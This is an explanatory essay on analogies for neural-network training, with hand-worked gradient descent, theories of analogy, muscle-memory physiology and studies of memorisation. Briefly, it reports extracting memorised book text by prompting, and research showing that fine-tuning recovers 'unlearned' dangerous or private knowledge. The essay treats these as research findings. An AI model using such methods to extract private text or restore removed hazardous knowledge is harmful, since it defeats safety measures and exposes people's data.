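# Analogies for neural-network learning, from muscle memory to compression: what they capture and where they mislead

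## What does training change in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat" or the opening of a sentence into a guess at its next word. The output depends on the input and on many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The weights stop changing when training ends, so everyone who uses the network afterwards uses the same ones.

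Teachers, journalists, judges and engineers explain training by comparing it to something familiar, such as exercise or file compression. A comparison is good if it matches what training does to the network's numbers, which readers can follow with school arithmetic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard description of a network as layers of simple processing units, called "neurons" by loose analogy with biology. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. In a network for images, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces the edge detectors, without a programmer writing them, because weights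 that pick out edges give a lower error than weights that do not.

Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular setting of billions of weights, and equates that setting with the model's "knowledge". The entry puts the word in quotation marks, which seems right, because you can't tell from looking at a list of numbers what kind of knowledge it amounts to.

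### One weight, worked by hand

The smallest possible network has a single connection. Its output is y = wx, where x is the input and w is the only weight. Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each giving an input and its correct output. The weight starts at 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

Training needs a measure of error. Take half the mean of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers:

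E(w) = ½ × ½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 1.25 (w − 2)²

The examples are fixed, so the error depends on the weight alone. The tutorial *Gradient descent* draws the same conclusion for networks of any size: error depends on predictions, predictions depend on weights, and so a change in the weights changes the error. Plotted against w, the error here is a valley with its floor at w = 2. Its slope at any point is 2.5 (w − 2). Gradient descent is the procedure of moving the weight downhill, by an amount equal to the slope times a small number, the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

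- At w = 0 the slope is −5, so the weight rises by 0.5, to 0.5. The error drops from 5 to about 2.81.
- At w = 0.5 the slope is −3.75, so the weight rises by 0.375, to 0.875. The error drops to about 1.58.

Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 2. After twenty steps the weight is 1.994, and further steps bring it closer to 2 without quite reaching it. Training a large network follows the same procedure, with a slope for every weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input.

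Training produces the number 2, which amounts to the rule "double it". When the network receives 10, which was in neither example, it outputs 20. Correct performance on cases that were not in the training data is called generalisation.

The final weight, 2, also contains no record of the examples that produced it. Had the training data been (3, 6) and (5, 10), the same procedure would have overshot to 3.4, fallen back to 1.02 and, after more swings, settled at 2. Many other pairs that obey the rule would also lead to 2, given a suitable step size, so nobody could work out from the final weight alone which pairs were used. Real networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the same data, and different data will usually produce different weights. But the one-weight case shows that training can capture what the examples have in common without storing the examples themselves.

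### An exception to the rule

If we add a third example, (3, 7), which breaks the rule, no single weight fits all three. Gradient descent settles on the weight with the least error, w = 31/14, or about 2.21. The network then outputs 2.21, 4.43 and 6.64 instead of 2, 4 and 7, so the new example has made the first two outputs slightly wrong, and the third is still slightly wrong too.

More weights can help, depending on what they are connected to. A curve with three weights, y = ax² + bx + c, reproduces all three examples exactly when a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1, but it no longer follows the rule, since it gives 56 for the input 10. Another option is to keep w and add one weight, v, that counts only when the input is 3. Starting from zero with the same step size, gradient descent first pushes w too high, to about 2.10 after ten steps, when v has reached only 0.52. As v keeps growing, it accounts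 for more of the exception, and w falls back. After four hundred steps, w is 2.001 and v is 0.994.

| Model | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, first two examples only | 2, 4, 6 | 20 |
| One weight, all three examples | 2.21, 4.43, 6.64 | 22.1 |
| Curve with three weights | 2, 4, 7 | 56 |
| One weight plus a switched weight | 2, 4, 7 | 20 |

The bottom row of the table both doubles numbers outside the training data and holds one particular example that no rule would have supplied. The second is usually called memorisation, though *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, notes that the literature has several definitions of the term. The most careful one comes from Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor. In *The Files are in the Computer*, they say a model has memorised a piece of training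 data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They distinguish this from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy. Memorisation happens during training and is a fact about the weights, whether or not anyone asks for the output.

The words "that specific piece" matter. The switched model outputs 2 for the input 1, as the example (1, 2) requires, but it has not memorised (1, 2) in any interesting sense, because training without that pair produces the same final weights. Without (3, 7), however, v stays at zero and the output for 3 becomes 6. A right answer to a training question is therefore weak evidence of memorisation when a rule would give the same answer.

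Somebody who knew where the exception lay put the switch in by hand, so the example doesn't show whether training a real network would find such an arrangement unaided. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model in which one fixed rule labels most of the training examples and a coin toss labels the rest. It measures generalisation error, the share of new inputs on which the trained model departs from the rule, and memorisation error, the share of coin-toss examples whose labels the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the many-input relative of y = wx, no strength of penalty on large weights made both errors reasonably low. Models with far more weights could achieve this, but spare capacity was not sufficient by itself. Of two such large models that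 differed in the fixed function inside their units, one fitted nearly all the coin-toss labels while still following the rule well, roughly as the switch did, and the other, roughly like the curve, did not.

The same team then trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, mixing in 1,228 pictures of cars, each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog", among 6,144 training images. After training, they froze every layer except the last, and refitted that layer under penalties of different strength. A network whose earlier layers had kept their random starting weights showed the old trade-off, and the version that did best on new cats and dogs had lost many of the car labels. In a four-layer network with trained weights, the best version on new cats and dogs still gave all 1,228 cars their assigned labels. Farné and colleagues do not explain how training produces this arrangement, or claim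 that the extra layers cause it.

A network's outputs can be a poor guide to what its weights contain. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which sums wrap round, here after 113 instead of 12. They trained the networks on half of all possible sums and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At the 80% level, the networks answered new sums poorly. But when the researchers kept only the dominant repeating pattern in each unit's weights and removed the rest, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. The weights had already contained the rule, alongside the memorised errors. Liu and Lu knew what to keep because mathematicians already knew what a solution to this task looks like. No such guide exists for most things a large model does.

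### Tokens, context and fine-tuning

Most of the arguments over analogies concern language models, the networks behind chatbots. Their inputs and outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. The models are trained to predict the next token in a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the". A trained model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the training text, the larger the error. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, just as it did with the single weight. Developers call this main phase pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months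 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

To write text, the computer picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question even though its weights have not changed. According to Lemley and Cooper, when a model is given the opening words of a memorised passage, one continuation is far more probable than the others at every step, so the passage comes out more or less word for word. They obtained nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from one model in this way, but the same method failed on another novel from its training data. The failure does not prove that the model had not memorised the second novel, because a different prompt might have worked.

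A model's context is the text it receives while in use: the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Context and weights both shape the answer, and people often confuse them. In y = wx, the context corresponds to x. Changing x from 3 to 10 changes the output from 6 to 20 but leaves w at 2. Similarly, if someone pastes a tenancy agreement into a chatbot and asks about the notice period, the answer depends on the agreement, but the agreement does not change the weights, and a new conversation starts without it. The agreement could affect the weights only if the company later used the conversation as training data. Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly do so by saving notes outside the network and adding them to the context later.

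A model can be trained further in this way at any time, so Lemley and Cooper call it fixed only with respect to the moment of use. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a general model that receives extra training on radiological images. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it starts from the trained weights. If the finished doubling network, w = 2, is fine-tuned on (1, 3) and (2, 6), its weight moves to 2.25, then to about 2.44, and on towards 3. The network now triples its input and can no longer double it, because both rules use the same weight. In a large network, fine-tuning on one subject may leave most other abilities intact or may damage them, depending on which weights move and how far.

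Five analogies for what training changes in a network are in common use. A muscle grows stronger through exercise and holds no copy of the exercises. A practised skill, such as touch-typing, is an ability to do one kind of thing. The typist may be unable to put it into words, and can regain it quickly after years without a keyboard. A compressed file is a shortened version of an original, which a suitable program can restore exactly or approximately. A database keeps each fact as a separate entry that somebody can look up, correct or delete. A reader leaves a library with an understanding of its subjects and perhaps a few passages learned by heart. These analogies differ in what they imply remains in the weights when the examples are gone: an ability, a shortened copy of the examples, a set of separate entries, or several of these together, as in the network with one weight for the rule and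 another for the exception.

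## When does an analogy explain, and when does it mislead?

The five analogies for training can't all be right about everything, though each sounds reasonable. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how analogies succeed and fail, mostly with examples from physics and medicine. In their terms, the source is the familiar thing in an analogy, and the target is the thing somebody wants to understand.

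Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid analogies out in two columns in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), one for the source and one for the target. A row of the table belongs to the positive analogy if both things have the property, and to the negative analogy if only one of them has it. It belongs to the neutral analogy if the source has the property and nobody yet knows about the target. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who explains the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), traces the three names to earlier work by John Maynard Keynes, the economist. For a muscle and a network, the table might begin like this:

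| | Muscle | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Each of many repetitions changes it a little | Each of many training steps changes the weights a little |
| Negative | It shrinks if nobody uses it | The weights stay the same if nobody uses the network |
| Neutral | Lost strength returns faster than it first came | A lost ability may or may not return faster: somebody has to test it |

The neutral row is the useful one because the other two record what people already know. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attract the electrical fluid, but not whether they would attract lightning. He guessed that they would and called for an experiment to find out.

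The number of properties two things share is a poor guide to how strongly an analogy between them supports a conclusion. Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compared swans with line segments. If swan A has the same colour as swan B, and B has the same colour as C, then A has the same colour as C, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too. According to Bartha, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies, because such a rule would have to account for which similarities are relevant, and that depends on the subject.

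Hesse tried to capture relevance by requiring that the shared properties be causally linked, in the source, to the property being inferred. She also rejected any analogy whose target was known to lack an essential property of the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid, but Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha calls both requirements too strict. Franklin knew of no cause that linked his twelve properties to the thirteenth, and which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

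In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Bartha argued that a good analogical argument has to state a clear relationship that can be generalised. The source must have a clear connection between the shared properties and the further property being inferred, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. In one of his examples, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To test this, Bartha would start from the proof about rectangles. If the sides are s + d and s − d, the perimeter is 4s whatever d is, and the area is s² − d², which is largest when d is 0. Making two unequal sides equal therefore increases the area. The same step works for a box. If we keep the height and surface area fixed and make two unequal edges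 of the base equal, the volume increases, so the largest box can't have unequal edges.

The argument that an unused chatbot will get worse, as an unused muscle weakens, can meet the first condition but not the second. An unused muscle shrinks because the body breaks down its tissue, and no similar process acts on the numbers stored in a chatbot's network.

An argument that meets both conditions makes its conclusion plausible, meaning worth investigating, but the conclusion can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks. For many years they searched the light from atoms for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork, until quantum theory explained the light in an entirely different way.

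### Relations and surface features

Hesse and Bartha asked when people should accept an analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner studied how people understand one, and published her structure-mapping theory in 1983. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) explains the theory with the old comparison between the hydrogen atom and the solar system. An attribute describes a single thing, such as the sun being hot, while a relation links at least two, such as the sun attracting a planet. People who hear that the atom is like the solar system carry over the relations but not the attributes, so they infer that the nucleus attracts the electron and the electron circles the nucleus. A fair objection to the analogy therefore concerns its relations rather than attributes such as the sun's yellow color. One such objection is that electrons don't really circle the nucleus like planets,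 as physicists have since found.

People carry over some relations in an analogy more readily than others. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they transfer the fact that the sun is heavier than a planet but not that it is hotter, because only mass helps determine which body circles which. Gentner and Gentner call this preference for connected relations systematicity. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, still defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. By this standard, a network's lack of a blood supply doesn't count against the muscle analogy.

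But beginners often miss relations. The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018) reports that novice students sort physics problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on a slope, while expert physicists sort them by the principle that solves them. People new to neural networks may also judge an analogy by its surface features.

Systematicity is also a better guide to how people interpret an analogy than to whether its conclusion is true. Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Today's frozen Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But because cold hinders life, the ancient planet is more likely to have supported it.

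### Water, crowds and circuits

People might say electricity "flows" without ever reasoning from water. To test whether analogies affect thinking or only vocabulary, Gentner and Gentner set problems on which two common analogies for electricity should lead to different mistakes. One compares electricity to water moving through pipes, and the other compares it to a crowd moving through passages.

The problems started from a circuit with one battery, which drives the current, and one resistor, which hinders it. Students had to work out how the current would change if a second battery or resistor were added, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

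| Addition to the circuit | Current | Water picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Rises | A tank on top of another doubles the height and so the pressure | No obvious counterpart |
| Battery in parallel | Stays the same | A tank beside another leaves the height and pressure unchanged | No obvious counterpart |
| Resistor in series | Falls | A second narrow pipe is one more obstacle | People must pass a second gate after the first |
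| Resistor in parallel | Rises | A second narrow pipe still looks like one more obstacle | A second gate beside the first lets twice as many people through |

In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics solved the problems and then reported how they had pictured electricity. The results cover only 15 of them: seven who had pictured a fluid throughout and also understood how water tanks behave, and eight who had consistently pictured moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. The evidence is thin, though. Gentner and Gentner claim significance at the 5% level, but their published statistic (4.53, with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom) falls slightly short of the usual cut-off of 4.67. And because the students had chosen their own pictures, the groups may have differed in other ways.

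In one interview, a subject who pictured electric current as flowing water predicted that two resistors in parallel would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the same subject imagined two gates side by side, realised that twice as many people could get through, and correctly concluded that the current would increase.

In their second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the analogies to eighteen students who knew little or nothing about electronics. Each student read a page that explained circuits using water tanks, water pumps or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The mouse group did better on resistors in parallel. In 93% of their answers, the current was at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. This was a lenient standard, since the current actually rises. On another task, which counted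 only answers that the current rises, the figures were 71% for mice, 50% for pumps and 40% for tanks. That difference was not significant, with only five to seven people in each group.

Contrary to the prediction, students who had learned about water tanks did no better than the others on batteries in parallel. Gentner and Gentner found that only 35% of these students' answers about flow from combined tanks were right. The students could hardly apply to batteries a relation they didn't understand in water tanks. Similarly, somebody who hears that training is like compressing a file will apply to training whatever they already believe about compressed files, true or not.

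### Rowing crews and blood vessels

People can also be misled by an analogy whose source they know well. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) collected errors that medical students made in open-ended discussions of the heart, the circulation and muscles. A common teaching analogy compares the tiny contracting units inside a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. Parts of each unit pull somewhat like oars, but rowers pull in time with one another, which wrongly suggests that the units do too. Because oars can tangle, students think the units can also tangle and so fail to produce force. Nothing about a crew corresponds to the width of a unit, so students overlook that a muscle fibre gets narrower as it lengthens.

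Students can make such errors without taking the analogy literally. Teachers use household pipes to explain what opposes blood flow, and medical students know that blood vessels, unlike pipes, aren't rigid. But in a rigid pipe with a steady flow, the only important obstacle is resistance, which depends mainly on the pipe's width. So students explain stretchiness through width too, reasoning that a stretchy vessel can widen or narrow, which changes the resistance. They miss a separate effect that stretchy walls have on a pulsing flow, even though most of them were taught a complete account of it in their courses.

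Spiro and colleagues report that students made these errors even when teachers and textbooks had stressed an analogy's limits, and that over time students kept the analogy and forgot the caveats. Gray and Holyoak (2021) say that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen is still valuable in a biology lesson if the instructor recognises the comparison's shortcomings, for example, that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Spiro and colleagues accept single analogies for beginners and object to them only when students need to understand the full mechanism. Spiro and colleagues give no counts and refer readers to other publications for methods and results, so it is hard to tell from their account how common the errors were, or how many students would have made them without the analogy.

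As a remedy, Spiro and colleagues propose adding further analogies, each chosen to supply what an earlier one leaves out or gets wrong. For the muscle, a teacher might look for one familiar object that narrows as it stretches and another whose parts pull at different times. The circuit problems support the idea, since tanks help explain batteries, gates help explain resistors, and neither analogy explains both well. Explaining a network that holds a rule in one weight and an exception in another may also take two analogies.

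### Technical terms that sound like metaphors

Physiologists call the stretchiness of a blood vessel "compliance". Some of the students in a study by Spiro and colleagues took the word in its everyday sense and pictured vessels that surrendered to the blood or obeyed orders from the nervous system. "Memorisation", "compression" and "training" carry the same risk, because each is both an everyday word and a technical term for something that happens to a network.

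At a July 2023 workshop in Honolulu on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) and the law, lawyers assumed that the computer scientists' term "pre-training" meant preparing the data before training began, when it is the first phase of training itself. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn that words such as "learn" and "memorize" can lead people to think that a machine does these things by the same mechanisms as a human. A network doesn't set out to memorise anything, as an actor does with a script, and the training procedure treats the examples that it ends up memorising like all the others. The network with the switched weight memorised (3, 7) through the same slope calculations that gave it the doubling rule. People also use the word too broadly when they say that an image model has "memorised" an artist's style,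 because a likeness of style is not memorisation in the technical sense.

It doesn't follow that the technical claims are only figures of speech. Lemley and Cooper defend them against two writers on copyright. As they describe it, Aline Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) argues that memorisation is a metaphor, not exactly like storing a file, and therefore irrelevant to copyright. Matthew Sag accepts that some memorisation matters in law, but objects to the word "compression" because it suggests things like MP3 files. Lemley and Cooper agree that training a model isn't literally like making a ZIP or MP3 file. In their view this is a point about the everyday comparison only, and whether the weights encode a passage closely enough for somebody to recover it is a separate question. A successful extraction shows that they do, whatever people call it. They add that lawyers don't give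 up terms such as "fair use" just because outsiders misunderstand them.

Cooper has a stake in this dispute as a co-author of *The Files are in the Computer*, which Larroyed criticises, but the reply seems right. It is also compatible with the workshop's warning, which Cooper helped to write. People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who accepts that a model has memorised a page may assume that it will recite the page on request, as an actor would, when that can depend on the prompt and on chance. Courts have begun to rule on whether models contain copies of their training data, so either mistake could have practical consequences.

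### A test in four steps

The failures described above suggest a test for any analogy about neural networks:

1. State which relation is supposed to hold in both the source and the network.
2. Derive a prediction from it that could turn out to be false.
3. Check the prediction against mathematics or experiment.
4. Record where the comparison stops.

The second step needs the most care. Muscles and skills both improve with repetition, so a network's improvement with training isn't evidence for one analogy over the other. The most informative predictions are those that differ between rival analogies, as predictions about resistors do between the water and crowd analogies of electricity.

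Gradient descent, for example, is often pictured as a ball rolling into a valley. In both, the slope determines the movement, which leads downhill to the lowest point. But a ball gathers speed on its way down, so the analogy would lead us to expect the weight to run past the lowest point and come back before it settles. That didn't happen in the one-weight network trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the weight crept towards 2 without ever passing it. The weight did overshoot with the pairs (3, 6) and (5, 10), but only because the steps were too long for such a steep valley. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1 on those pairs, each step removes 17% of the remaining distance and the weight never crosses 2.

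The comparison doesn't hold for speed, because a ball's next movement depends on the slope and on how fast the ball is already moving, whereas the weight's next movement depends only on the slope. A ball in thick syrup, which can't build up speed, is a closer match. However, many developers use gradient descent with "momentum", which adds part of the previous step to the next one, and the ordinary rolling ball is the better analogy for that variant.

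## Is training like building muscle or practising a skill?

The phrase "muscle memory" covers three different things. The first is muscle growth, as when exercise enlarges a weightlifter's muscles. The second is motor skill, which lets a pianist play the notes without conscious thought. The third is what physiologists usually mean by the phrase: people who return to the gym after months away often regain lost muscle faster than they first built it. Someone who compares training a network to muscle memory could mean any of these, and they lead to different expectations.

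Motor skills depend mainly on the brain. Popular Science's *Muscle memory is real, but it’s probably not what you think* (2019) explains that practice strengthens connections between neurons, especially in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In string players, the area for the left hand, which presses the strings, is unusually large. Psychologists call memory for skills procedural. People acquire it by repetition and often can't put it into words. It differs from semantic memory, which holds facts, and episodic memory, which holds events from a person's own life. The article wrongly classifies cycling as episodic, a label that fits remembering the afternoon you learned to ride but not the procedural skill of staying upright.

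### What a muscle keeps after a break

Michigan Public's *After a break from strength training, muscle memory may help* describes a trial that exercise physiologist Eeli Halonen and his team ran with more than 40 untrained people. About half lifted weights for 20 weeks straight. The others lifted for 10 weeks, rested for 10 and lifted for another 10. They lost muscle size and some strength during the break, but returned to their earlier level after five weeks of retraining and finished the trial level with the first group.

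One explanation is that muscle fibres, the long cells that make up a muscle, may keep the nuclei they gained while growing even after they shrink, which may help them grow back faster. Most cells have a single nucleus, which houses the DNA, but a muscle fibre can have hundreds, and each supports the part of the fibre around it. When a fibre grows, stem cells fuse with it and add their nuclei.

The best-known evidence that muscle fibres keep the nuclei they gain comes from a 2013 experiment on mice, which *Muscle memory theory* (Sitko, Castillo-García and Valenzuela, 2025) describes. Researchers enlarged the animals' muscle fibres with steroids and then stopped the treatment. Three weeks later the fibres had shrunk to normal but still had 42% more nuclei than those of untreated mice. When the researchers then overloaded the muscles for 14 days, the fibres of the treated mice grew by 44% and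 those of the untreated mice by 17%. After a three-month wait, about an eighth of a mouse's life, the treated mice's fibres still had more nuclei and still grew faster. If human muscle behaves the same way, an athlete who once used steroids might benefit for years, and Sitko and colleagues think this could justify lifelong bans.

Serrano, Dupont-Versteegden and Murach (2025) read the same experiment differently in their reply, *Muscle memory theory*. They point out that in one leg muscle, untreated mice had about 0.7 nuclei per fibre cross-section, while treated mice had about 1.0 straight after the steroids and 0.8 three months later. On these rounded figures, the treated mice had lost roughly two thirds of the added nuclei. In Murach's own studies, mice that had trained on weighted running wheels lost about a fifth of the nuclei in some of their leg muscles after three months or more of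 rest. Older adults who trained for six months and then stopped for a year returned to their original fibre size and number of nuclei.

Rahmati, McCarthy and Malakoutinia (2022), in *Myonuclear permanence in skeletal muscle memory*, pooled results from 147 articles and concluded that the nuclei are not permanent. Rodents kept the ones they had gained through exercise, but people did not. But the human evidence was thin. Their table lists only four studies in which people trained and then rested, and training had clearly raised the number of nuclei in only one of them.

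A later experiment, reported in *Muscle memory in humans* (Cumming, Reitzner and colleagues, 2024), filled part of this gap. Twelve people trained one arm for 10 weeks, rested for 16 weeks and then trained both arms for 10 weeks. After the rest, one type of fibre in the previously trained arm still had 33% more nuclei than in the other arm. According to Sitko and colleagues, those fibres then grew by 30%, against 14% in the other arm, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. So the extra nuclei lasted at least 16 weeks, but it is unclear whether they helped the fibres grow. In *Skeletal muscle memory*, Pérez-Castillo, Ruiz-Caride and colleagues (2025) still consider it an open question whether added nuclei persist indefinitely.

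The other main explanation is epigenetic, involving chemical marks that affect how readily a cell uses a gene without altering the gene itself. In *Human Skeletal Muscle Possesses an Epigenetic Memory of Hypertrophy*, Seaborne, Strauss and colleagues (2018) examined eight men who trained for seven weeks, rested for seven and trained for seven more. Training removed marks that tend to reduce gene activity. On some genes the marks stayed off through the rest period, even though muscle mass returned to its starting level. The men gained more muscle the second time, but they also lifted heavier loads, and there was no comparison group. In *Human skeletal muscle possesses both reversible proteomic signatures*, Hulmi, Halonen and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar trace in muscle proteins, and Serrano and colleagues report that some of these proteins were still elevated after a ten-week break.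 The review *Epigenetic Skeletal Muscle Memory* sensibly counts a change as memory only if it outlasts the training that caused it and has an effect again when training resumes.

### The comparison at its strongest

A year of exercise thickens a muscle, but nobody could examine the muscle and work out what its owner lifted on a particular day. Its owner lifts with the changed muscle from then on. Similarly, training changed the doubling network's weight, and the network then used that weight to calculate its outputs, though the weight contained no list of the training pairs.

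In this form the comparison is a good one, and it corrects the common idea that a network must look up its training examples in order to answer. It also leads to predictions about what training leaves behind, some of which differ from what a practised skill would suggest:

| Question | Muscle tissue | Practised skill |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a record of each session? | No | No, though the person may remember some sessions separately |
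| Does a lost gain come back faster? | Usually, though the cause is in dispute | Yes |
| What happens without use? | It shrinks after a month or so | It can survive for years |
| What does the gain help with? | Anything that needs strength | The practised task and others close to it |

### Traces of single documents

The doubling network is too simple to settle whether a large model keeps traces of individual training examples. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this question in two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They took a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training data and estimated mathematically how much each document in it influenced a given answer. Measuring this directly would have meant removing one document at a time, retraining the model and seeing how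 its answers changed, which would have taken far too much computation.

Researchers compared how language models use their training documents to answer factual questions and to solve simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem usually had a similar influence on other slope problems. The most influential documents often showed how to solve such problems, with a formula or computer code, and seldom contained the answer itself. For factual questions, the models relied on a mostly separate set of documents for each question, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones.

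The muscle comparison therefore fits the mathematical answers better than the factual ones. Many worked examples contributed to one general ability, much as many workouts strengthen a leg, whereas a factual answer depended more on a few particular documents. The estimates are approximate and cover only part of the training data, so an answer that seemed to be missing may have been in a document outside the sample.

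Training also leaves detectable traces of much smaller pieces of text, at least for a while. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained each model once on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in its original training data. He then paired each sentence with a new one and checked whether the model's error was lower on the sentence it had seen. Nearly all the models passed this test with very high accuracy, even when the two sentences differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Orhan compares the results with a 1967 psychology experiment and estimates that the models recognised sentences better than people do.

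Recall was harder. When Orhan gave the models the first half of a sentence, they were far from completing it reliably after one exposure, but most did so almost perfectly after three. One session on a sentence can leave a trace specific to that sentence, whereas nobody could recover the details of a single lift from a muscle. The experiment doesn't show that the weights record when or where the model met the sentence, so the trace is not an episodic memory in the psychologists' sense.

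### Relearning what was lost

Psychologists call the effort that people save when they relearn something "savings". A network with one weight can't show savings in any interesting way, because nothing is left of the earlier learning after fine-tuning changes that weight. Once fine-tuning has moved the doubling network's weight from 2 to 3, getting back to within 0.01 of 2 takes 17 steps, compared with 19 from a blank start at 0, but only because 3 is closer to 2 than 0 is. If fine-tuning had taught the network to multiply by −3 instead, getting back would take 22 steps.

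*Why Retraining Can Be Harder Than Training* (Koch, 2024) gives an example in which earlier learning slows later learning. A perceptron, a very simple network that answers yes or no, uses three weights to predict whether customers will buy a phone, based on whether it has a keypad, a touchscreen and a low price. In the 2000 data, customers buy only the cheap phone with a keypad, while in the 2007 data they buy touchscreen phones at any price. A perceptron that had learned the 2000 preferences needed three passes through the 2007 data to learn the new ones, whereas a blank perceptron needed only one.

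But Koch's example tests something different from savings, because the second task contradicts the first on three of the four phones. A weightlifter who returns to the gym isn't asking the muscles to do the opposite of what they did before. To test for savings, we have to train the perceptron back to the 2000 preferences, which is easy to do by hand. The perceptron multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and a positive sum means a sale. If the sum for a phone isn't on the right side of zero, training adds the phone's features to the weights when customers buy it and subtracts them when they don't. With the phones in an order that reproduces Koch's results, the numbers of passes are:

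| What the perceptron had learned before | Passes needed to learn the 2000 preferences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| The 2007 preferences only | 5 |
| The 2000 preferences, then the 2007 preferences | 4 |

When the retraining starts, the perceptrons in the last two rows give the same answer for every phone, and both are wrong about three of the four. But the one that had learned the 2000 preferences before relearns them sooner, because its weight for a low price is still 1, while the other's is 0. Price no longer mattered to customers in 2007, so the later training could leave some of the old weight in place. The advantage is small and varies with the order of the phones. In the order of Koch's table, the counts are 5, 5 and 4. It still meets the standard for muscle memory, since the leftover weight outlasts the first training and helps when that training resumes.

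Relearning one thing can also bring back another that nobody has practised. For example, a network with two inputs and weights of 1 and 2, which adds up its weighted inputs in the same way, correctly gives 4 for the inputs (2, 1) and 5 for (1, 2). Fine-tuning it to give 5 for (1, 1), where it used to give 3, raises both weights by 1 and changes the two old answers to 7 and 8. Retraining it on only the first old example then brings the weights to 0.8 and 2.4. The answer for (2, 1) returns to 4, and the answer for (1, 2) falls from 8 to 5.6, most of the way back to 5. A blank network trained on the same single example would give 3.2 for (1, 2). Repairing one old answer repaired most of the other because the fine-tuning had pushed both weights in the same direction.

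In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained networks on a set of associations and then on some new ones, which blurred the old set. Rehearsing a few of the old associations restored all of them. To keep the new learning from being lost, Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that fades by itself. The rehearsal changed the fast weights, which temporarily cancelled the blurring.

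The same effect matters for "unlearning", in which developers try to make a language model lose dangerous or private knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned such models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts from pre-training, so most of that information was still in the weights after unlearning, even though the models had stopped giving it in their answers.

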